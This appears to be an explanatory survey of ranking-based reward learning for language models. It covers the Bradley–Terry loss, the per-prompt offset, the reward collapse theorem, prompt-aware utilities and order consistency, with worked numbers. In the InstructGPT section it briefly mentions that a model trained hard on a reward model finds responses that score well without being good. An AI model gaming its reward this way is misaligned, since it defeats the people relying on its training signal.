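# Fine-grained and prompt-dependent reward models as alternatives to ranking-based reward learning

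## How reward models learn from rankings

A reward model is a program, usually a language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers use the score to train another language model to write responses that people like, or to pick the best of several responses it has written. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request, so reward models have to learn from human judgements. These are mostly rankings, in which a person orders two or more responses to the same prompt. Ranking-based reward learning means fitting a reward model so that its scores reproduce that order.

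Ranking response A above response B does not show how much better A is, whether A is any good, or whether the prompt had one right answer or many acceptable ones. Researchers have proposed more informative signals, including ratings, graded preferences, separate scores for separate qualities, and written criteria for each prompt. None has replaced the plain ranking. People may provide these signals less reliably, and some uses of a reward need only an order, so an alternative is worth adopting only if it leads to better responses when used for training or selection.

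### From comparisons to a trained model

Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a number, and its parameters are adjusted to make outputs with high numbers more likely. In RLHF, the number comes from a reward model trained on human judgments. Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the method its modern form in 2017 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained simulated robots and game-playing agents. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 of these choices performed nearly as well as agents trained with the true reward.

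OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, applied the method to general-purpose language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, the contractors ranked several sampled responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Third, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to score higher. A penalty kept its text close to what it wrote before this last step, because a language model trained hard enough to raise its scores finds responses that score well without being good. The contractors preferred the answers of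 a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

Each comparison adds only a prompt, a winning response and a losing response to the dataset. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline, while the other suggests saying you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. The labeler picks the polite response, which is recorded as the winner.

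The reward model trained on these records is typically a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe as keeping only the output at the final token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one). The preference labels usually come from people, a prompted language model, or both.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training sequence. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it beside instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF mostly handles style and subtler preferences that are hard to measure, where checkable right answers are also hardest to find.

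### The Bradley–Terry model

Turning orders into scores requires an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. It has a long history in sports statistics, where the scores are playing strengths and the comparisons are games. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the model sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ at

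$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, and equal scores give one half. Zeng and colleagues motivate the formula by assuming that a person perceives each response's reward plus random noise and picks the response with the higher total. If the noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the logistic formula holds exactly.

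Training then looks for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. Writing $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser, that amounts to minimising the average of the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If two responses have scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39 and 2.72. The predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring response is therefore 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. If the labeler prefers that response, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler prefers the other one, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to the scores is about 2.7 times as large.

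Ouyang and colleagues interpret a difference in reward as the log odds that a labeler will prefer one response to the other, so a gap of 1.0 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. The gap measures how reliably people choose a response, and only indirectly how much better it is. Two answers that differ by one misspelt word may get a wide gap, since almost everyone would choose the one without the error. If two very different essays divide readers evenly, they get no gap, however strongly each reader feels.

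The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair of responses were equally hard to judge and the contractors judged independently, about 84% of them would favour the more popular response, which corresponds to a reward gap of roughly 1.6.

When every label on a pair ranks the same response higher, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens. It is 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it never reaches a minimum. Practitioners therefore try to limit this widening. Lambert reports that most train for only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% whatever the gap. In the limit, training on rankings can lead to reward collapse, where every prompt gets the same distribution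 of rewards.

### The offset that no comparison fixes

If the same two responses have scores of 102 and 101, the difference is still 1, so the probability is still 0.73 and the loss is still 0.31. The loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. Replacing $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y) + c(x)$ therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. Here $c(x)$, called the prompt offset, can be any number that depends only on the prompt.

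Suppose a reward model scores the responses to one prompt 2.0 and 1.0, and the responses to another 0.5 and −0.5. Adding 100 to both scores on the second prompt does not change the order within either prompt or the fit to the labels, but the worst response to the second prompt now scores 99.5, far above the best response to the first. *Poolwise* (2026) reports a check of this on real reward models, in which subtracting a separate offset for each of 378 prompts changed no within-prompt order.

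Statisticians have long known of the free constant. Fang and colleagues write that it is usually removed by requiring all scores to sum to zero or by setting one item's score to zero. Zeng and colleagues likewise point out that many reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, and that a unique one can be identified only if the reward of some reference response is already known.

Comparisons leave rewards less determined in language-model training than ratings in a tennis league. Fang and colleagues note that a global ranking requires comparisons that link all the items into one connected network. Tennis players who have never met are linked through common opponents, but labelers only compare responses to the same prompt, so nothing links responses to different prompts. A different constant can therefore be added to the rewards for each prompt without affecting any comparison. The 2017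 experiments by Christiano and colleagues mostly avoided this problem because the clips in a pair generally began from different situations, so the comparisons linked those situations. They still found that the comparisons left the overall level of the rewards undetermined, and they rescaled the rewards to an average of zero.

OpenAI similarly shifted its reward model's output so that its contractors' own example answers scored zero on average, according to the longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The same shift applies to every prompt, so it doesn't change the offsets between prompts. No label in the training data determines those offsets, though they may still turn out to be sensible, because a single network scores every prompt and what it learns on one affects its scores on others.

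### Rankings of more than two responses

A labeler who has read a prompt and two responses can rank a few more with little extra effort. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time so that they could collect comparisons faster. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. The order A, B, C, D gives six: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Nine responses give 36. Each pair enters the loss in the same form, whether the two responses are adjacent in the ranking, like A and B, or far apart, like A and D.

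The pairs overlap heavily. When OpenAI first shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. Lambert explains that the averaging also stops prompts with long rankings from dominating the training. Processing the pairs together also saves computation, since the model processes each response once instead of once per pair.

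An alternative is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats the ranking as a whole. In this model, the labeler chooses the best response from the full set, then the best of the remainder, and so on, each time with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. For responses with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probability of that order is 0.67 for the first choice times 0.73 for the second, or 0.49. With only two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt still doesn't change these probabilities, so longer rankings provide no information about the offset with either method.

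### Why developers asked for comparisons

Although a reward model outputs numbers, Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of absolute scores, mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily. This was especially true for robot control and for tasks with no programmed reward, such as teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. They reported this from experience on the project, without a measurement, so they left open whether people rate less reliably than they compare.

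The researchers replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, and fitted one reward model to its comparisons and another to its exact scores. On the robot tasks the comparisons worked much better, probably because the true rewards varied so widely in scale that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. The program's scores contained no human error, so the result shows how hard the scores were to fit, not how good human ratings are. Ratings on a five-point scale would not vary so widely, so the difficulty may not apply to them. The paper also notes that the size of the reward matters for learning on the robot tasks, which is a point in favour of cardinal information (amounts that one can compare) over ordinal information (an order alone).

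InstructGPT's labelers ranked several responses at once, for the stated reason that it was faster. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had labelled no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call this agreement quite high for such a complex task, but it does not show that ratings would have done worse. The same contractors also rated responses from 1 to 7, but those ratings were used for evaluation.

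Lambert's more general intuition is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This is a strong argument for collecting judgements instead of demonstrations, but it supports ratings just as well as rankings.

### What "fine-grained" can mean

A fine-grained reward is any reward that gives more information than the order of responses. This extra information can take several forms, each of which addresses a different complaint about rankings, and a method may provide only some of them. For example, a rating from 1 to 5 shows how good a response is and how much better or worse it is than another, but it still combines all the response's qualities into one number.

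- The size of differences. A ranking records a narrow win and a rout in the same way, yet training reacts to the size of the gap. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that, under some training settings, even a small gap can shift a large share of a language model's probability from one response to another.
- An absolute level. The winner of a bad pair still wins, and as Lambert observes, every response in a comparison may be wrong.
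- A spread that varies with the prompt. A question about a capital city splits its responses into right and wrong, while a request for career ideas has many good answers of similar merit, but a ranking of four responses looks the same in both cases.
- Separate attributes. One number cannot show that a response is safe but unhelpful, an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).
- Parts of a response. A verdict on a whole answer does not locate the faulty sentence or the wrong step. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, accordingly distinguish rewards for a complete output from rewards for single tokens.
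- A distribution in place of one number. A middling score can mean that everyone found the response mediocre, or that half the readers loved it and half hated it.

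## Why training on rankings can give every prompt the same spread of rewards

A reward model trained on rankings for long enough can end up spreading its scores in the same way for every prompt, because a ranking looks the same whether a prompt has one right answer or many. Song, Cai and colleagues (2023) explained this effect in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* and named it reward collapse. They presented the paper at a workshop on preference-based learning that year and revised it in October 2025.

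The paper contrasts a prompt asking for the capital city of New Zealand with one asking for a short story about your best friend. Answers to the first are right or wrong, so their rewards should be either high or low. Stories come in every degree of quality, so their rewards should fill a continuous range. A reward model that gives every prompt the same spread must get at least one of these wrong, either by splitting the stories into high and low scores or by giving some correct answers middling scores.

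### One sum for every prompt

Suppose a labeler has ranked $n$ responses to a prompt $x$, with $y_1$ the best and $y_n$ the worst. Song and colleagues study training that maximises

$$\sum_{x} \sum_{i<j} U\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big), \qquad 0 \le r \le 1,$$

where $U$, the utility function, is an increasing function of the gap between a better response and a worse one. Its shape determines how much a further widening of the gap adds to the total. Choosing $U(z) = \log \sigma(z)$, the log-sigmoid, gives the standard Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed.

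The total has one term per prompt, and each term contains only the scores of that prompt's responses. A network with enough parameters can set all these scores independently, so it maximises the total by maximising each term separately. Every term is the same expression in $n$ scores. The wording of the prompt and responses doesn't appear in it, because a response enters only through its rank. So the scores that maximise the expression for the New Zealand question also maximise it for the short story.

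This argument works only if the expression has a single maximum, which it does when $U$ is strictly concave, meaning that each further widening of a gap adds less than the one before. If two sets of scores with different gaps both reached the maximum, averaging them would average each gap, and concavity would make the sum higher than the maximum, which is impossible. The two sets must therefore have the same gaps and can differ only by a constant. This is why the paper's first theorem allows a constant $c(x)$ for each prompt, which is the prompt offset.

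Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 removes even that freedom. Raising the top response's score or lowering the bottom one's always increases the sum, so the sum is largest when the top response scores 1 and the bottom one scores 0.

The limit still depends on the number of responses. A prompt with four responses would have a different limit from one with nine. Two prompts with the same number of responses would share a limit, even if one were a question and the other a story.

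### Four responses, then many

With four ranked responses there are six pairs, and for the simplest utility, $U(z) = z$, the sum over them reduces to

$$3r_1 + r_2 - r_3 - 3r_4.$$

The first two scores have positive weights, so they rise to 1, and the last two fall to 0. (With an odd number of responses the middle one cancels out of the sum, and any score will do for it.)

The logarithm behaves differently. Since $\log z$ falls to minus infinity as a gap closes, no two responses can tie. The top and bottom responses still score 1 and 0, and by symmetry the two in the middle score $a$ and $1-a$. The sum becomes

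$$2\log(1-a) + 2\log a + \log(2a-1),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $5a^2 - 5a + 1 = 0$, so $a$ is about 0.72. The utility $-1/z$ penalises small gaps more heavily still. It gives 0.68, close to the 0.67 of perfectly even spacing.

Most reward models use the log-sigmoid, which gives the same scores as $U(z) = z$ when rewards must stay between 0 and 1. Its slope falls only from 0.50 at a gap of 0 to 0.27 at a gap of 1, so it is nearly a straight line over this range. Lowering the second of four responses slightly from 1 gains 0.50 per unit against the top response but loses 0.27 against each of the two below it, a net loss of about 0.04 per unit.

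| Utility $U(z)$ | Scores of four ranked responses | Spread for very many responses |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | half at 0, half at 1 |
| $\log \sigma(z)$ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | clusters at exactly 0 and 1, the rest in between |
| $\log z$ | 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 | Beta(½, ½), densest near the ends |
| $-1/z$ | 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 | uniform |

The last column shows the limit as the number of responses goes to infinity. Song and colleagues found exact formulas for this limit under several utilities, and most of the formulas are Beta distributions. A symmetric Beta distribution, Beta$(a,a)$, has a density proportional to $[t(1-t)]^{a-1}$ for scores $t$ between 0 and 1. The density is highest near 0 and 1 when $a$ is below 1, and flat when $a$ equals 1.

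For $U(z) = z^{\gamma}$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, $a$ is $(1-\gamma)/2$. For $\log z$ it is ½, and for $-z^{-\gamma}$ it is $(1+\gamma)/2$, which rises to 1, the uniform case, at $\gamma = 1$. The more heavily a utility penalizes small gaps, the more evenly the scores spread. Under $\log z$, about 41% of responses score below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% under $-1/z$.

The log-sigmoid has a finite slope at zero, so it allows ties, and a positive share of responses gets exactly the same score at each end of the scale. If scores run from 0 to 1, about 38% of responses fall at each end and 23% in between. With a range this narrow, collapse under the standard loss would therefore give stories the same spread of rewards as answers to a factual question.

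### Choosing the utility by prompt

Since using one utility for every prompt gives every prompt the same spread of rewards, Song and colleagues propose a prompt-aware utility, which differs by kind of prompt. For closed questions they use $U(z) = z$, which drives the scores to 0 and 1, and for open-ended requests they use $-1/z$, which spreads the scores out. For prompts that mix the two, such as a request for a story set in a real battle, $z^{\gamma}$ and $\log z$ give spreads in between. Only the training loss uses the prompt's type, so the finished reward model needs just a prompt and a response.

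Annotators or a language model could supply that label by rating how open-ended a prompt is. The paper also suggests classifying a prompt by how varied its responses are. This method is questionable, though, because a hard arithmetic problem has one right answer but may still get a different wrong answer on every attempt.

In the limit, the remedy is equivalent to using a fixed table of target scores. For four responses, the targets are 1, 1, 0 and 0 if the prompt is closed, and 1, 0.68, 0.32 and 0 if it is open-ended. A developer could get the same result by training the reward model to predict those numbers directly. The rewards on the training data therefore depend only on the ranking and on whether the prompt is labeled closed or open-ended.

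### The two experiments

In one experiment, Song and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters, as a reward model on 128 prompts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. Each prompt had five ranked responses, for a total of 640 responses and 1,280 comparisons, and training ran for 10 epochs (passes through the data). The model had about two million parameters for every response, so if a reward model can reach the limit that the theorem describes, this one should.

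The other experiment used DeBERTa V3, a smaller model built for analyzing text, on 8,192 synthetic questions. Response length stood in for quality, so the correct order was always known and there were no labeling errors.

Late in training with a fixed utility, different kinds of prompts developed the same reward distribution. The paper reports that prompt-aware utilities substantially reduced this effect. These results are good evidence that real networks can approach the theorem's limit and that the choice of utility affects the resulting spread of rewards. They are weaker evidence about the quality of those rewards, because the researchers had specified which spread each prompt in the synthetic data ought to have, and a reward model passed the test by reproducing the shape built into its own loss. The researchers did not check the prompt-aware scores against human judgements of response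 quality or train a language model on them.

The first experiment is also far from ordinary practice. InstructGPT's reward model learned from more than 250 times as many prompts.

### Scores without limits

The theorem requires scores with upper and lower bounds. The usual reward model produces unbounded scores, so when all the labels on a pair agree, the gap between the two responses' scores can keep growing.

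In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) use an example of three options, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, to show how much damage this can do. The dataset compares the first option with the second 1,000 times, and with the third only once. The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the first gap. The single comparison favours the better option with probability 0.73 and the worse one with probability 0.27, and in both cases the best-fitting gap is infinite. So in about a quarter of such datasets, a reward model trained to the limit places an option with a true reward of 0 infinitely far above the best one.

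This failure differs from reward collapse and is arguably worse, because it gets the order wrong. Both come from fitting each label completely when there is only one label to fit. Zhu and colleagues recall the standard result that the fitted rewards converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, provided the mix of pairs stays fixed.

Reward collapse disappears under those conditions too. Suppose a hundred people compare two correct answers to the New Zealand question and split evenly, while all hundred prefer either of them to "Auckland". The sum for this prompt now contains the vote counts, which differ from those for a short story, and the fitted gap between the two correct answers is zero. Comparisons can therefore carry information about the spread if enough people judge each pair. RLHF datasets seldom include that many judgments per pair, and even then the gaps would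 reflect agreement among the judges more than the quality of the answers.

### Stopping early

Reward models are usually trained for only one epoch to prevent overfitting. This also protects against reward collapse, because training stops long before the loss converges. *RLBFF* (2025) trains Bradley–Terry models for one epoch, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* does the same for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

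It is less obvious why stopping early should make the spread depend on the prompt. A reward model could be just a lookup table, with a separate adjustable score for every response, all starting at zero. If every prompt has four ranked responses and receives the same updates, each response's score depends only on its rank after any number of updates. Stopping early would make the gaps between scores smaller, but the spread would still be the same for every prompt.

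A neural network behaves differently because it scores all responses with the same parameters. It represents two answers that both name Wellington similarly, so an update that raises one score tends to raise the other, and separating the scores takes many passes. Two stories may have very different representations, so their scores separate quickly. After one epoch of training, the scores still largely reflect these similarities, whereas training to the limit lets the network fit each response independently. Early stopping therefore works only as well as the network's representations capture which responses are alike.

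*ResponseRank* (2025) makes a similar argument about smoothness and reports a relevant measurement on synthetic data. Each item was a list of 20 random attributes, a randomly generated network assigned it a true value, and the label always favoured the item with the higher value. A small Bradley–Terry model trained on 50 comparisons, with 200 passes through the data. On new items, its predicted distances had a correlation of 0.53 with the true ones. The labels contained no noise and did not show how strong each preference was, so anything the model learned about distance came from generalising across similar items. But the items did not belong to prompts, so the model never had to give different kinds of prompt different spreads.

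Training reward models for only one epoch is also less customary than it was. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced a test set for reward models, included an experiment that varied the number of epochs, the data and the underlying language model. Eight of its eighteen best models had trained for two epochs. Training a reward model for more than one epoch did not in itself worsen the language models that were then trained with it through reinforcement learning.

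*ResponseRank* compared two and three epochs of training on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between language-model responses. Two epochs gave better accuracy on held-out MultiPref comparisons, but three gave better results on RewardBench 2, mainly in a category that tests whether a response keeps to the prompt. Two or three passes over a large dataset are far from 10 passes over 128 prompts, and these studies compared epochs by benchmark results, without tracking how the spread of scores changed.

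The "Ties" prompts in RewardBench 2 do test the spread of rewards. Each has several correct answers. To score well, a model must rate every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct ones. A model that spaced all responses evenly would fail the second requirement whenever a prompt had three or more correct answers. The 70-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model released with the benchmark scored 88.3 out of 100, and the 8-billion-parameter one scored 76.4.

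The Ties results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns the prompts a model has trained on and a point in training that these models had probably not reached. They suggest that reward models trained on ordinary comparisons can give equally correct answers similar rewards on new prompts. Reward collapse is best understood as the outcome the training objective pushes towards, though common practice seems to stop well short of it.

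### A shape without new information

When training runs to the limit, a prompt-aware utility gives closed and open-ended prompts different spreads of rewards. These may not be the right spreads, because the utility for closed prompts always gives half the responses a reward of 1 and the other half a reward of 0.

Suppose seven of eight answers to the New Zealand question say Wellington and one says Auckland. A labeler asked for a strict ranking puts Auckland last and has to order the seven correct answers by something else, perhaps politeness or length. With $U(z) = z$, the top four answers score 1 and the bottom four score 0, so three correct answers get the same reward as the wrong one. If only one of the eight had been correct, three wrong answers would have scored 1 along with it.

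Placing the boundary properly requires knowing how many answers are correct, and neither the ranking nor the label "closed" contains that information. A labeler could give the number directly, or it could come from checking the answers against a rubric written for the prompt.

The utility for open-ended prompts has a similar limitation. It spreads a set of stories evenly from 0 to 1 whether they range from dreadful to superb or are eight nearly identical drafts. In the second case, a language model trained on those rewards would learn from trivial differences as if they were large.

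The closed utility also discards information from the ranking. Four ranked responses give six comparisons, and scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 reproduce only four of them. This may be desirable for a factual question, since the order among correct answers is often arbitrary, but it loses useful information if somebody has wrongly labelled the prompt as closed.

The diagnosis holds despite these objections. If the ranking is the only information about the prompt in the loss, training to completion cannot produce a spread of rewards suited to that prompt. One label per prompt adds only a little information, so it improves the result only a little. It can separate questions from stories, but not an easy question that nearly every response gets right from a hard one that nearly every response gets wrong.

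### What later work did with the idea

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, criticise prompt-aware utilities on practical grounds. Developers have to know the type of each question in advance, finding it out takes extra labelling, and the method may fail on questions with both open and closed parts. Their alternative learns a scaling factor $\tau$ for each pair of responses, using the loss

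$$\min_{\tau_0 \le \tau \le \tau_{\max}} \; -\tau \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\tau}\right) + \rho\,\tau,$$

where $\rho$ is a constant that the developer sets. If people agree strongly about a pair, the best $\tau$ is the upper bound, and the reward gap becomes larger than under the Bradley–Terry model. If they are divided, the best $\tau$ is the lower bound and the gap shrinks. Take bounds of 0.1 and 5, with $\rho$ set so that the switch comes at about 80% agreement. A pair on which 60% of people agree then gets a gap of 0.04 instead of 0.41, and a pair on which 95% agree gets 14.7 instead of 2.9.

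Those figures assume that the share of people who agree is known. It is not known when each pair has only one label, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge of their own analysis. In training, the best $\tau$ for a pair depends only on the current gap between its two scores. Using the best $\tau$ for each pair leaves a single function of the gap, the same for every pair and every prompt. That function is another fixed utility, so if scores had limits and training ran to the end, the maximisation problem would again be the same for every prompt. The scaling factor changes the shape of the shared spread of rewards but does not make it depend on the prompt.

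It may still be a better shape. The method improved the trained policies in simulated robot control and text generation by Llama-2 7B. The Llama model was trained with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. These results show that changing how a loss treats large and small gaps can improve the trained model. The experiments did not test whether the spread should vary with the kind of prompt.

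Developers can also reshape rewards after training the reward model. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) subtracts the score of a reference response from the score of another response to the same prompt, then applies the log-sigmoid to the difference. The subtraction cancels the prompt offset, and the log-sigmoid makes improvements count for less once a response is good. For example, rising from 2 points below the reference to level with it adds 1.43 to the transformed reward, while rising from 2 points above to 4 points above adds only 0.11.

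The resulting spread depends on where the responses fall relative to the reference, so the share that score high can vary between prompts. This works only if the original gaps reflect more than rank. In a fully collapsed model they would reflect rank alone, and transforming them could not recover the number of correct answers.

Other papers use "reward collapse" for something unrelated. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), it means a training failure that doesn't involve rankings and occurs in reasoning models given a bonus for brevity. Their reasoning shrinks below a threshold, such as 500 tokens on the mathematics test MATH-500, and their accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 or more training steps.

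The theorem follows from its assumptions in a few lines, and no one seems to have published a refutation. No one appears to have repeated the two experiments on a larger scale either, or to have trained a language model with prompt-aware rewards and compared its responses with those of a model trained with an ordinary reward model. Such a comparison would have to specify the training algorithm, because some algorithms rescale the rewards within each prompt, which removes part of the difference.

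## Which uses of a reward need more than an order

Some ways of using a reward model depend only on the order of its scores, so the wrong spread of rewards doesn't affect them. In others, the size of each gap between scores, or the general level of a prompt's scores, directly affects how the language model or its training data changes. So whether rankings are enough depends on what the comparisons determine about the reward and which part of the reward the algorithm uses.

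### What comparisons determine

Real choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. If people prefer A to B with odds of 2.7 to 1 (73%), and B to C with the same odds, then under the model the odds multiply, and they must prefer A to C with odds of 7.4 to 1 (88%). If they prefer A to C only 73% of the time, no scores for A, B and C can reproduce all three percentages.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the comparisons, without assuming that true scores exist. For any two responses $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$, they take the ratio of how often $y$ beats $y'$ to how often $y'$ beats $y$. The Bradley–Terry model fits if and only if this ratio always equals $h(x,y)/h(x,y')$ for some positive function $h$. The score is then the logarithm of $h$.

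They also show what kind of data collection guarantees a fit. It is enough to draw the winner and the loser independently for each prompt, the winner from a distribution $p_+$ and the loser from a distribution $p_-$. The score is then

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}.$$

Taking every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one meets this condition. The resulting score measures how much more typical a response is of the strong model than of the weak one, which is not necessarily how much better it is. If a developer instead writes each winner by editing the loser, the condition is violated and the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

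When it does not fit, training still produces scores, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that these match the true choice probabilities as closely as possible. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The scores can therefore change with the mix of pairs collected, even when people's preferences stay the same. In the example with three preferences of 73%, a developer who collects all three pairs equally often gets a model that predicts 66%, 66% and 80%, with a reward gap of 0.68 between A and B. A developer who hardly ever compares A with C gets predictions of 73%, 73% and 88%, with a gap of 1.0 between A and B.

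A synthetic experiment in the same paper shows that more data do not solve this problem. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came close to their target whether or not the data fitted the model, but the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data fitted the model and 6.6 points when they did not. Circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, are an extreme case of this problem.

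Even when the model fits, a finite dataset may give the wrong order. Pukdee and colleagues trace this risk to two quantities, margin and connectivity. The margin is the true reward gap between two responses. An error of 0.3 in the estimated gap can reverse a true gap of 0.2 but not one of 1. Connectivity, written $\lambda$, measures how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter when the reward model is used. For any threshold $k$, the share of pairs that the model orders correctly is at least the share with a true gap above $k$, minus a term proportional to $1/(k^2\lambda)$.

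They tested this on real data by training simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and measuring their accuracy on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. HH-RLHF, which leans towards safety, had large margins but low connectivity, and training on it gave 74% accuracy. SHP had smaller margins but over four times the connectivity, and gave 78%. UltraFeedback's own training data had the largest margins and fairly high connectivity, and gave 82%. Four datasets are too few to establish the relationship, and the model trained on UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on the same kind of data.

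### What noise reveals about size

Comparisons show how much better one response is than another only through how often people disagree, and estimating the size of the difference requires an assumption about the noise in their choices. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, attribute that noise to annotators' personal biases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses follows the same logistic distribution for every pair and prompt.

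Replacing the logistic distribution with a Gaussian one gives the older Thurstone model, which infers the same order of rewards but different gaps between them. If 95% of people agree on one pair and 73% agree on another, the first pair's gap is 3.0 times the second's under the logistic assumption and 2.7 times under the Gaussian. For a pair with 99.9% agreement, the gap is 6.9 or 5.0 times that of the 73% pair. The two models differ most where nearly everyone agrees, and telling them apart there would take thousands of labels per pair.

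The assumption of equal noise on every prompt is harder to defend. Suppose readers' biases vary twice as much for poems as for explanations of tax rules. The same difference in quality then produces half the reward gap for poems. A reward model could therefore give each kind of prompt a different spread of rewards just because readers disagree more on some kinds, even if the responses differ equally in quality.

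Reward-model data rarely show label noise directly. Sun and colleagues contrast these data with a chatbot arena, where people compared 130 language models in 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per model. A typical reward-model dataset has half as many comparisons as responses, so each response appears once and each pair has one label. The reward model therefore has to learn the size of a reward gap from other, similar pairs. If responses like A beat responses like B about 73% of the time, it can learn a gap of about 1.0. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can recover the true reward differences this way as comparisons accumulate, provided that the true reward varies smoothly with the network's representation of the text and the logistic assumption holds.

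*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) works out which pairs are worth labelling to learn the size of a reward difference. The information in a comparison grows with the squared difference between the two responses' representations, multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first wins. The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even match, 0.20 at a reward gap of 1 and only 0.007 at a gap of 5. The easiest pairs to label are therefore poor guides to the size of a difference. The paper compares them to a game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. In the simplest case, with a single feature, a comparison is most informative at a gap of about 2.4, where 92% of people would agree on the better response.

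### The case for needing only the order

Sun and colleagues argue that developers don't need to know how far apart the rewards are. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 identify the best response as well as scores of 100, 1 and 0 do. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward also keeps the responses in the same order. They call this property order consistency and propose it as the goal of reward modelling. The Bradley–Terry model achieves it by predicting choice probabilities, which is harder than getting the order right and perhaps unnecessary.

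Their definition also covers responses to different prompts, so the same transformation must apply to every prompt. Ordinary comparisons cannot guarantee this because they allow a different transformation for each prompt. This weaker property is enough for picking the best response to one prompt.

People's labels contain errors, so a reward model can only be fitted to a noisy order. Sun and colleagues prove that a model which reproduces the noisy labels well enough must also get most of the true order right, if annotators make fewer mistakes as the true reward gap widens. However, this guarantee is weak for realistic labels. The guaranteed accuracy is better than chance only when the reward model agrees with more than 98% of the labels. If all pairs are equally hard, even a perfect model would agree with only about 84% of the labels from InstructGPT's contractors. The support for order consistency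 is therefore mostly experimental.

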